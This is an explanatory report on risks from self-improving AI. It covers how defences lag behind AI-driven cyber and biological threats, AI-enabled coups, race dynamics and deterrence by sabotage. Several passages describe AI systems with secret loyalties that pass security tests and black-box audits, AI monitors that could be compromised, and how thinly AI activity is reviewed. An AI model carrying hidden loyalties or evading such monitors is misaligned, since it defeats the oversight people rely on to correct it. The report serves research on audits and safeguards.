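MacAskill and Moorhouse include AI takeover among the results, but most of the results they list could happen even if AI did exactly what people asked. Several involve weapons: engineered diseases, swarms of tiny drones, far larger nuclear arsenals, and machines that build objects atom by atom and could make weapons nobody has yet imagined. They note that a drone swarm is already much cheaper to build than to defend against.

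Rapid progress could also force people to make some decisions too quickly. Governments might have to decide whether AI systems deserve legal rights before anyone knew whether those systems could feel anything. If each copy of an AI had a vote, the systems that copied themselves fastest would gain the most political power. Countries might also need new rules for claiming resources in space, where the last major agreement has barely changed in nearly 60 years. And if AI could argue persuasively for anything, people might stop listening to arguments, including sound warnings about the other dangers.

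MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a higher risk of global catastrophe in each year of rapid change, but they don't claim that rapid progress would be worse overall than slow progress. Rapid progress could bring cures and wealth, and richer societies tend to spend more on safety.

### What happens if defences take a fixed time?

A simple example shows how the danger grows. Call a threat "open" from the time someone could carry it out until most people have protection against it. On average,

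open threats = new threats per year × years needed to build each defence

Suppose a serious new threat appears every five years at today's pace, and each defence takes five years to build. Society is then undefended against one threat at any time. If research becomes ten times as fast, two threats appear each year. If defences still take five years to build, society is undefended against ten threats at once.

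AI could shorten some parts of building a defence, such as the design, but perhaps not others, such as getting equipment into every hospital. Let *s* be the speed-up, *F* the years that stay fixed and *V* the years that shrink as research speeds up. Then

open threats = (s / 5) × (F + V/s) = (s × F + V) / 5

| Speed of research | All 5 years fixed | 2 years fixed, 3 shrink | All 5 years shrink |
|---|---|---|---|
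| Today's pace | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Twice as fast | 2 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Ten times as fast | 10 | 4.6 | 1 |

In the last column, speed makes no difference because defences keep pace with threats. In the other columns, the fixed part eventually makes up most of the delay. At ten times the pace, AI cuts the three flexible years to about four months, but the two fixed years alone leave four or five threats open.

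Acceleration alone can sharply raise the risk in each year without raising it over the whole period. In this example, a century's worth of progress brings 20 threats. If each stays open for five years, the total exposure is 100 threat-years, whether the threats arrive over 100 years or over ten. When they arrive over ten, more of them are open at once, so the same exposure falls in fewer years.

Total exposure does rise if defenders can't work on every threat at once. Suppose they have the people and money to build two defences at a time, which is more than enough at today's pace. If the 20 threats arrive within a decade, 17 still lack a finished defence when the decade ends. Defenders finish the last defence about 50 years after the first threat appeared, and total exposure is about 460 threat-years. AI could add defenders, but only for work that AI can do. People would also have less chance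 to learn from one crisis before the next.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

One sufficiently bad invention could matter more than the other 19 in the example, which treats all threats alike. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful in part). A black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back because they can't un-invent a technology.

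Bostrom illustrates this risk with nuclear weapons, which only nine states have because they require material that is very hard to produce. But nobody knew that a bomb would require such material until physicists did the research. If anyone could have made a bomb from common household materials, a few people would have used one, and governments could hardly have banned the materials or kept the method secret for long.

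Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. He doesn't claim the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

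The hypothesis doesn't depend on how fast people invent things. If the urn contains a black ball, they will eventually draw it at any pace, and an intelligence explosion would only make that happen sooner. Speed still matters because, as Bostrom points out, vulnerabilities can close as well as open. One opens when somebody discovers an easy way to cause mass destruction, and it closes when protection becomes affordable. If the discovery comes from fast digital research and the protection from slow physical work, acceleration makes the discovery more likely to come first. AI could also create a vulnerability without any new weapon, by giving many more people the skill to use an existing one.

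Bostrom's remedy for a threat that has no affordable defence is to give governments the ability to watch everyone in real time. They might need that ability before the dangerous technology existed. Such a system could be a disaster in the wrong hands. He also describes narrower measures that would help with particular threats, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it.

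### Why the gap differs between cyber and biology

Cybersecurity is closest to the column in the example where everything shrinks. Attack and defence are both largely digital, so Chan and colleagues think both could move at the speed of AI. A model that can find a flaw in a program can often write the fix as well. But they acknowledge that human organisations could still slow defenders down. A fix has to be installed before it protects anyone, and a hospital may need to test it first or may depend on equipment whose maker no longer provides updates. These delays help attackers, who need only one machine that still has the flaw.

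Defending against biological threats involves much longer delays that faster research would not shorten. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads on its own, while people have to manufacture, transport and administer a vaccine. Official procedures add to the delay. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest one reason may be a rule requiring the agency to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. If infections doubled every week, a four-week delay would let them grow 16-fold.

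This comparison begins once a pathogen is spreading. Before that, physical work hinders the attacker, who needs materials, equipment and practical skill. A cyber attacker needs little more than a computer and a capable model. We should therefore expect AI to increase the number of cyberattacks sooner than the number of biological attacks, though a successful biological attack could be far harder to contain.

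### How fast is AI improving at cyber attacks?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete, judged by how long they take a human expert. For example, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 16-minute tasks 80% of the time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, 2026) reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. The length grows about 2.8-fold in a year at the slower rate and 5.9-fold at the faster one. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

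The test is now too easy to measure the best models well. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI also limits how much text a model can generate per task, which makes results comparable over time but understates what the models can do. Without the limit, they succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a figure.

AISI also runs simulated attacks on company networks. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second simulation, in three of ten attempts. These networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access to them. After testing an earlier version of Mythos Preview in April, AISI concluded only that it could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once it had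 access.

Newer tests by the security company Irregular are closer to real conditions because they use current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on the easy challenges rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra, and from 15% to 30% on the medium ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore strengthened its protections against misuse.

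Such protections give defenders time, but attackers may soon be able to download a similar model and run it without the protections. In July 2026 AISI found that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks. The gap had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. If this pattern continues, defenders will have about half a year to use a new capability before it becomes widely available.

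All of these figures measure skill at attacking. The same skill helps defenders, and AISI notes that defenders have reported significant advances in using recent models to find flaws. To judge which side gains more, we would also need to know how quickly organisations fix the flaws they learn about. None of these tests measures that, and fixing flaws is the part of cyber defence that AI is least likely to speed up.

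### Can AI turn a novice into a biologist?

The best public evidence on biology is a randomised trial that found no clear benefit from AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks over eight weeks in summer 2025. The tasks model the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Half the participants could use the internet without AI, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

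Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, the main outcome, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. Participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells, the only task common enough to analyse this way.

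So few people succeeded that the trial can't rule out an effect of AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further through the work. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it.

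These results are good evidence that practical skill was an obstacle for novices in 2025, even when AI could supply the theory. A real attempt would be harder in some ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. But the models are now more than a year old, and four hours of training may not have taught people to use them well. Hong and colleagues also suggest that trained biologists could benefit more than novices, since they can recognise a wrong answer and ask better questions. The team warns against using the trial as an estimate of the worst case.

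### Does slow adoption protect society?

The best-known reply to predictions of sudden change is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish between invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from a review in the law journal Jotwell, building a new language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting most law firms to use the tool is diffusion. An intelligence explosion would speed up invention, but companies would still have to develop products, reorganise their work and comply with regulations. In a presentation of the argument, Narayanan predicts that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". Physical experiments, such as drug trials, also slow progress.

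The argument from slow adoption is strong for the economy but much weaker for weapons. AI can't transform the legal profession until thousands of firms adopt it, whereas an attack may need only one group to use it once. Slow adoption could even make matters worse if criminals start using a new model within days while hospitals take years to use it to defend themselves.

In their follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that the speed of diffusion supports their view of the labour market, while their answer to misuse is resilience, meaning many separate defences throughout society. They prefer this to nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI away from dangerous people and so relies on a single chokepoint. AISI's finding that open-weight models are catching up supports their doubts about nonproliferation. But resilience also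 takes time to spread through society.

Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to MacAskill and Moorhouse on what to do next than their view of AI suggests. They warn that if governments don't invest heavily in resilience, they may have to resort to more burdensome and less effective measures. The two pairs differ more about how well things are going. Narayanan says in his presentation that there is work to do to prepare for catastrophic risks "but we're on track".

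### Can defences come first?

A fixed delay does no harm if it's over before the threat arrives. This is easiest with defences that work against many threats, including unknown ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest installing ultraviolet lights that make indoor air safer, stockpiling protective equipment and setting up systems to detect new diseases. These might take years to put in place, but the work can start before anyone identifies the pathogen. In the worked example, if such defences covered half of the threats in advance, then at ten times today's pace, five threats would be open instead of ten.

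Companies and governments can also choose to use AI to help defenders first. A company could let the makers of important software use a new model to find and fix flaws before it releases the model more widely. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend gathering data now for the AI tools defenders will need, and removing rules that prevent officials from using the best models. They argue that getting useful AI even a few months earlier could matter a great deal during an intelligence explosion.

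Another option is to slow the explosion itself. If the 20 threats arrived over 20 years instead of ten, only five would be open at once, even with no improvement in defences. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose compulsory safety tests before release, though they think these would probably need international agreement. They also suggest speeding up AI software now, so that less room for improvement remains when AI takes over the research. That might make the peak less extreme, but it would also bring the first threats sooner, leaving less time to prepare for them.

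Preparing early doesn't help against a threat that has no affordable defence, which is Bostrom's worst case. It also means paying for protection against dangers that may never appear.

### What would each side have to show?

To prove their argument, MacAskill and Moorhouse would have to show not only that AI is speeding up research, but also that the research leads to attacks people can carry out. They would also have to show that defending against those attacks involves a long delay that AI can't shorten and nobody can complete in advance. In cybersecurity, this would require comparing how long organisations take to fix a flaw with how long AI takes to exploit it. In biology, it would require repeating the trial with current models, more participants and some trained biologists.

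Narayanan and Kapoor would have to show that attackers face delays like those of ordinary businesses, or that resilience is growing fast enough to compensate. Their forecast can't establish this, because *AI as Normal Technology* describes what they see as the median outcome and gives no probabilities. A catastrophe with a 10% chance of happening would not appear in a median forecast. Being "on track" in cybersecurity would mean that small hospitals and water companies, as well as large technology firms, have time to fix the flaws a new model finds before anyone can download an equally capable model, four to seven months later.

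## Could a small group use self-improving AI to seize power?

A small group could use AI to seize power if its systems were far better than everyone else's and could do work that now requires many people's cooperation. The group might be a head of government and a few aides, some generals, or the executives of an AI company. This could happen even if the AI does exactly what its operators want, so it doesn't require a misspecified goal.

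### Why rulers need other people

The best-known account of this danger, *AI-enabled Coups* (2025) by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that even a dictator can't rule alone. Rulers need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them may refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained the president and sent tanks into Moscow. Their coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

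A plot that needs many people is also hard to hide. Suppose it requires 500 helpers, and each has a 1% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the plot has a 0.7% chance of staying secret. With ten helpers, the chance is 90%. Real conspirators influence one another, and soldiers often wait to see which side is winning, so the actual odds would differ. But a leader who can replace most helpers with AI has far fewer people to persuade or fear. *AI-enabled Coups* warns that this could make a coup possible even in an established democracy.

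### Open loyalty, hidden loyalty and exclusive access

The simplest route is for a leader to replace staff with AI systems that obey only that leader. This could happen in the open, because each replacement would have an ordinary justification, such as saving money or reacting faster in battle. Human soldiers swear an oath to a constitution or a country, and some would refuse an order to arrest members of a parliament, whereas military robots that obey the commander-in-chief would carry it out.

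AI systems could also appear to serve the state or their users while secretly serving someone else, perhaps an executive at the company that built them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar give the example of military robots that pass every security test and later carry out a coup for the person who had them built.

Or a few people could have exclusive access to the strongest AI. If their systems were far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking and designing weapons, the group could use them to gain influence until nobody could stop it. Chan and colleagues mention targeted persuasion of key decision-makers as one way to do this.

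These routes can reinforce one another. Executives with exclusive access to a very capable system could use it to put hidden loyalties into the products they sell to an army.

Much of the dispute over the paperclip case is about whether an AI would want power. That question matters less here because some people clearly want power. The paperclip argument could still become relevant after a group seizes power, because a ruler who has replaced soldiers and advisers with AI has few people left who could stop those systems if they turned out to be misaligned.

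### What self-improvement changes inside a company

AI companies also depend on employees who can refuse orders or resign. Self-improving AI weakens this check first because it takes over AI research from those employees.

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, call this process "Handoff" in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). They divide it into handing over the work, the review of that work, and decisions about what to research and approve. By November 2026, companies had handed over most of the work and much of the review. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and staff read about 50 of those. Since the monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, people read at most about one in a million of all transcripts.

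Pistillo and colleagues are mainly worried that a misaligned AI could end up running the research. But the order in which AI takes over research tasks also affects which people have power. Decision-making is the least automated part of the research, and chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees still make the most consequential decisions. If they continue to do so while AI takes over the rest of the work, a handful of people could direct the equivalent of millions of researchers, and few employees would know what that workforce was doing.

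Companies have a strong incentive to continue, because waiting for people slows the work. Anthropic reports that sessions with its Claude models spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond.

Self-improvement could also spread a hidden loyalty. Someone who tampered with one system might affect every later one, if that system helped train its successors and passed the loyalty on. In experiments with self-improving agents, an insecure instruction has already survived in this way. The tampering might take only brief access to the training process, whereas a human conspiracy has to keep recruiting people.

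### How much is a four-month lead worth?

Faster progress also makes any lead more valuable. Suppose a rival will take *L* months to reach the leader's present level, and the leader has been progressing at *s* times today's pace for the past *L* months. Then, in months of progress at today's pace,

size of the lead = L × s

| Lead in calendar time | At today's pace | Three times as fast | Ten times as fast |
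|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | 3 months | 10 months |
| 4 months | 4 months | 12 months | 40 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 21 months | 70 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 36 months | 120 months |

If AI progressed at ten times today's pace, a four-month lead would equal 40 months of progress at today's pace. Progress over the past 40 months shows how large that lead would be. Chan and colleagues note that in 2023 AI could complete only research tasks that take people seconds, whereas the best systems now complete tasks that take experts hours or days.

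A company's lead can also be measured by how many more AI workers it can run than a rival. At today's pace, AI software becomes twice as efficient about every 4.5 months. If the same gains apply to running AI, a company four months ahead can run nearly twice as many systems as a rival with the same chips, and a company 40 months ahead can run about 470 times as many.

The figure of 40 months assumes that progress ran at ten times today's pace for the whole four months. In the growth model that Chan and colleagues use, the pace would rise gradually over those months, from about three times today's to ten times. A four-month lead at the end of that period would equal about 20 months of progress at today's pace.

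The lead would grow much larger if the rival did not speed up. A company that began four months behind and stayed at today's pace while the leader moved ten times as fast would be more than nine years of progress behind after one year. But a rival that could copy the leader's methods might catch up sooner. To keep the gap at four months of progress, measured at today's pace, it would have to cut its delay to about 12 days.

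A lead in AI gives a group power over other people only if the group can put it to use. It could use better hacking or persuasion almost at once, but a better drone design is of little use without factories, materials and workers. A lead is therefore most worrying when a coup could rely on software, or on weapons and government systems that are already automated.

### Would other people catch up in time?

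The most direct reply is that nobody keeps a lead for long. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap on its capabilities index was eight points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An advantage of that size would not let anyone overthrow a government. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a longer lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities.

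But the delay that matters is how far others lag behind a company's best internal system, which the public may never see. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews conducted in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. Concentration of power was among the concerns they raised most often.

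Their reasons were mostly commercial. Releasing such a system would help competitors, and the computing power needed to serve customers could go to research instead. One researcher guessed that $100,000 of computing power might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries. A company could also sell a weaker version and keep the full one for itself.

Others expected financial pressure to have the opposite effect. A startup founder pointed out that AI companies have to raise billions of dollars every year, which requires growing revenue. Some thought the government would intervene, and one predicted an FBI raid. The interviews are a guide to the arguments rather than to what most researchers believe, because only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and some were recruited through personal recommendations.

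Commercial pressure makes secrecy difficult as long as research costs more than investors will fund without seeing products. That pressure may weaken if a company's internal AI becomes so productive that using it for research is worth more than selling access. Even then, leaks and staff who change jobs would spread some of what the company learned.

Downloading a model does not put someone on equal terms with its developer. An activist group or a small country could have the same model as a large company but only enough chips to run a few hundred copies. Rival AI companies are a stronger check because they have both models and chips. As long as several of them have similarly capable models, none has exclusive access to that level of AI. But they could lose their independence, for example if a government used powers meant to slow AI development against every company except one it favoured.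 Chan and colleagues mention this possible abuse.

Wider access makes a monopoly on AI less likely, but it gives defenders less time before attackers have the same capabilities. *AI-enabled Coups* recommends that companies share their best systems with several separate institutions rather than with everyone. A legislature or a court could then use AI as good as the executive's without making it available to criminals.

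### Can auditors find a hidden loyalty?

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues that researchers should prioritise defending against secret loyalties. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary by the same researchers, describes two ways these loyalties can vary. A model might favour whoever it secretly serves only after a particular signal, or it might look for opportunities all the time. It might also either carry out one fixed action or use its own judgement about what would help most.

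So far, researchers have created only narrow secret loyalties, and it is an open question whether current methods could produce broad ones. Lamerton and Roger trained versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, to favour one actor under particular conditions. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that auditors who could only talk to the models mostly missed the loyalty, and that asking a model directly never revealed it. Checking the training data reliably revealed it.

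False alarms were also a problem. In one test, the auditing system was given information about whom the model might favour and that it would do so by giving unsafe help. People who read the conversations found loyal behaviour in 40% of those with the smallest trained model, but they also found loyal-looking answers in 70% of those with an ordinary version of the same model, which had no planted loyalty. These figures are rough because there were only 20 conversations per model, but an audit with this many false alarms would not be much use.

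In July 2025, outsiders noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said that this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. The behaviour fell far short of helping anyone to seize power, but outsiders would have struggled to tell from the answers alone whether anyone had planned it.

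The position paper calls the threat addressable because a hidden loyalty has a specific beneficiary. Auditors can ask a model the same question about a company's chief executive and about comparable people, then compare the answers. They have no such starting point when looking for misalignment in general. The approach works best if auditors can guess who might benefit and the model doesn't detect that it's being tested.

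Checking training data depends on seeing all of it, and the people most able to hide a loyalty in an AI may control access to the data. They might also be able to compromise the AI that monitors other AI. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* therefore recommends strict limits on who can change the training process, and these limits would apply to executives too. It also advises governments to buy AI from several suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's AI could affect only part of a government, and to get their testing tools from a different source than the systems they test.

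### Could soldiers, or AI, refuse?

Soldiers and officials can still refuse to help a small group seize power. No country has replaced its army with robots, and data centres need electricity, maintenance and physical protection, all of which involve people. This dependence on people is the best reason to think a coup carried out mainly by AI is not imminent.

Refusal could become a much weaker check well before full automation, though. Small forces have carried out successful coups while most of the army stayed in its barracks, so a plotter might need to automate only a few units. Similarly, if AI handles an interior ministry's surveillance and planning, the minister needs less help from people who might object. AI models already serve millions of military personnel on classified networks and support targeting, according to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*. People still make up the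 armed forces, but some of the information they would use to judge an order may come from AI. If states eventually stop needing most of their citizens' work, this check could weaken further even without a coup.

One proposal is to design AI agents to refuse orders to break the law, as a conscientious soldier would, even when their operator insists. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should do this, and they contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which would do whatever their operators wanted. Christoph Winter, a co-author of that paper, also co-wrote the later one by Chan and colleagues, which suggests that governments consider requiring their AI systems to follow the law.

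Training AI systems to refuse illegal orders would be a strong safeguard against an official who uses AI but cannot change it. If thousands of systems in a government all refused to falsify an election, the official would again need people to do it. The safeguard would be weak against whoever controls the training, because that person could remove the refusal from the next version. It would also be weak against hidden loyalties, since a model might follow the law in every test and still make an exception for one person.

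The law may also be unclear when it matters most. In a disputed election, both sides may claim to be the legal government, and an AI would have to decide whose orders to follow. A leader with a majority in parliament might change the law first and then seize power without breaking it. Developers could tell an AI to follow the courts in such cases, but that helps only while the courts are independent.

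Having AI reject some orders is also in tension with the usual aim of keeping it under control, because people worried about the paperclip case want systems that accept correction. The two aims are compatible if the AI refuses illegal orders but doesn't resist being switched off or retrained. But a leader who is free to retrain the AI can remove its refusals, so people have to be the final safeguard against a coup.

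### Who checks the people in charge?

No single person should be able to alter an important AI system without others knowing, so outsiders need some way to see what happens inside AI companies. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider placing independent auditors inside some of them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly stations inspectors at power plants. An auditor who works at a company every day could ask why a system was trained in secret, or why an executive had access that the company's rules forbid.

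Existing rules reveal little about how companies use AI for their own research. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting frameworks, such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, either do not adequately cover this use or do not specify what companies should measure. Pistillo and colleagues describe companies' disclosures about handing work over to AI as voluntary, sporadic and based on each company's own measures. They propose that a US government body set a common standard focused on how much review and decision-making companies have given to AI. Almost all of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed supported more transparency, but they were divided over firm limits on what companies may build.

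Transparency to the government helps against a company executive planning a coup, but much less against a president planning one, and it could even show the president which systems to take over. The auditors would therefore have to answer to more than one authority, such as both the legislature and the executive branch. Chan and colleagues also propose publishing key information about the AI that governments use, and giving citizens access to AI that can help them detect and challenge governments' unlawful uses of AI.

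Such safeguards can take years to establish. If a legislature began work only once AI was progressing at ten times today's pace, and took two years to pass a law, AI would make 20 years' worth of progress at today's pace before the law passed.

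## Could a race to self-improving AI lead to war or to a gamble nobody wants?

Competition between companies and between countries makes it harder for one group to seize power with AI, but it also creates dangers. A company might start a self-improvement process it considers too risky because it expects a competitor to start one anyway. A government might attack another country's AI projects because it fears falling behind. Both are structural risks in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, because a more careful leader on one side might not remove them.

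### When is the race a Prisoner's Dilemma?

People often describe the AI race as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Conitzer (2026) tests this description with a small model in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* Two players, such as companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement or wait. A player that starts gains 1, and each start causes expected damage of *r* to both players. This *r* is unrelated to the returns to research effort in the growth model.

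Expected damage is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. For example, a 10% chance of a loss 15 times as large as the benefit gives an *r* of 1.5. If the damages from two attempts add up, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first in each cell.

| | B starts | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A starts | 1 − 2r, 1 − 2r | 1 − r, −r |
| A waits | −r, 1 − r | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, starting changes A's payoff by 1 − *r*, so A does better to start if *r* is below 1 and to wait if it is above 1. But if both start, each gets 1 − 2*r*, which is negative once *r* exceeds 1/2. The race is a Prisoner's Dilemma only when *r* is between 1/2 and 1.

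| Value of r | Both start | Only one starts (starter, other) | Both wait | What sensible players do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/2 each | 3/4, −1/4 | 0 each | Both start, and both gain |
| 3/4 | −1/2 each | 1/4, −3/4 | 0 each | Both start, and both lose |
| 3/2 | −2 each | −1/2, −3/2 | 0 each | Both wait |

The bottom row is surprising. Many people who worry about the race think self-improvement could kill everyone, which would put *r* far above 1. If they are right and the damages add up, starting would hurt a company more than it helped, so a company that understood the risk would stop without any agreement. The task would then be to convince each company of the risk, rather than to get them all to sign an agreement.

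### The flammable house

However, a second attempt at self-improvement may not add any risk. Perhaps every attempt would end in the same disaster, no matter who begins it, or none would.

| | B starts | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A starts | 1 − r, 1 − r | 1 − r, −r |
| A waits | −r, 1 − r | 0, 0 |

If B waits, A still gains 1 − *r* by starting. But if B starts, A gains a full 1 by starting too, because A faces the same danger either way and only gets the benefit by starting. Suppose *r* is 3/2. If both wait, each gets 0, and neither wants to start alone and get −1/2. If both start, each gets −1/2, and neither wants to stop alone and get −3/2. This is a Stag Hunt, a game with two stable outcomes, one better for everybody. Players reach the better one only if they expect each other to choose it.

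Conitzer describes two tenants who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If it is, a single candle will burn it down, and the risk is high enough that neither tenant would light one if they lived there alone. Yet once one tenant lights candles, the other loses nothing by doing the same. Conitzer finds it crazy that anyone would end up in this situation, but suggests that the tenants might drift into it if they had always burned tiny, harmless candles and each expected the other to carry on after the shops began to sell only large ones. AI companies are similarly used to everyone pressing ahead with less dangerous systems.

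Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two models. The table below adds a middle case, in which a second attempt causes half as much extra damage as the first.

| Value of r | Damages add up | Second attempt adds half | Second attempt adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Both gain by starting | Both gain by starting | Both gain by starting |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | Prisoner's Dilemma | Both gain by starting | Both gain by starting |
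| 2/3 to 1 | Prisoner's Dilemma | Prisoner's Dilemma | Both gain by starting |
| 1 to 2 | Neither should start | Stag Hunt | Stag Hunt |
| Above 2 | Neither should start | Neither should start | Stag Hunt |

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side gains by breaking an agreement, so the agreement needs enforcement. In a Stag Hunt, each side wants to keep the agreement as long as the other does, so policy mainly needs to reassure each side that the other will keep it.

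How much reassurance A needs about B depends on the danger. When a second attempt adds nothing, A should wait if the chance that B will start is below 1 − 1/*r*. This threshold is one-third when *r* is 1.5, two-thirds when *r* is 3 and 90% when *r* is 10. A player who thinks the danger is extreme should therefore wait even if it trusts its rival very little. The belief that a rival will start anyway is a good reason to start only if the player is nearly certain of it or thinks the danger is modest.

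### What the model leaves out

Both players in the model know *r* and agree on it. In October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group at an event organised by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI. The group tried to list the conditions under which self-improvement would make sense, and suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in cybersecurity to ensuring that AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks some members imagined a much stronger version of today's AI that stays mostly in the digital world, some imagined AI that runs factories and robots, and others imagined AI whose reasoning people could not follow at all. He concludes that nobody understands the risks well enough to call self-improvement safe.

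Disagreement about *r* can be enough to start a race. Suppose A thinks *r* is 1/4 and B thinks it is 3/2. A will start whatever B does. If a second attempt adds no danger, B's best response is to start too, even though B thinks the whole project is a mistake.

The model also gives a player no reason to fear second place. Conitzer notes that a rival's success might help or hurt the other player, and says this doesn't affect his argument. That holds if the effect is the same whether or not the other player starts too, but a player who fears falling behind fears a loss that starting can prevent. Suppose being left behind lowers a player's payoff by an extra 1, damages add up and *r* is 3/2. A player whose rival has started now gets −2 by starting too and −2.5 by waiting. It is still stable for both players to wait, but it is now also stable for both to start.

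Conitzer acknowledges that real decisions are less clear than pressing a button. Companies automate research a little at a time, and many attempts at self-improvement will go nowhere. He points out that people could create a clear decision by agreeing on a line nobody should cross. A government that fears a rival's project could also wreck it, rather than start its own or wait.

### Would governments attack first?

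In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that governments would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, and that the prospect of sabotage could keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

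Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that if a country tried to fully automate AI research, its rivals would try to sabotage the project. The country might turn a small lead into weapons nobody else could match, perhaps even a way to defeat nuclear deterrence. Its rivals could not rely on a promise to use that power peacefully, and they would also be in danger if the country lost control of its AI. They would start with covert interference and move on to physical attacks on data centres if that failed.

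According to Hendrycks and Khoja, states already have the means to sabotage a rival's AI project. The largest data centres give off too much heat to hide easily underground, security at most AI companies is lax, and the best chips come through a fragile supply chain. A government that expects its project to be sabotaged has less reason to start it.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one country could get so far ahead, because the United States and China are probably only months apart. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford says one of the strategy's main premises is that superintelligence leads to world domination. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated research could turn a lead of months into an unbeatable advantage. The growth model supports them on the size of a lead, but a software lead doesn't by itself produce factories or weapons.

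Even if the fear is justified, sabotage may not deter. Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at the research organisation RAND objected that a country loses its AI programme whether it stops voluntarily or suffers an attack. Conitzer's game makes the objection precise. When damages add up and *r* is 3/4, a player that starts alone gains 1/4. If a rival destroys the project with probability *q*, and this costs the starter a further *k*, the expected gain is

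(1 − q)/4 − q × k

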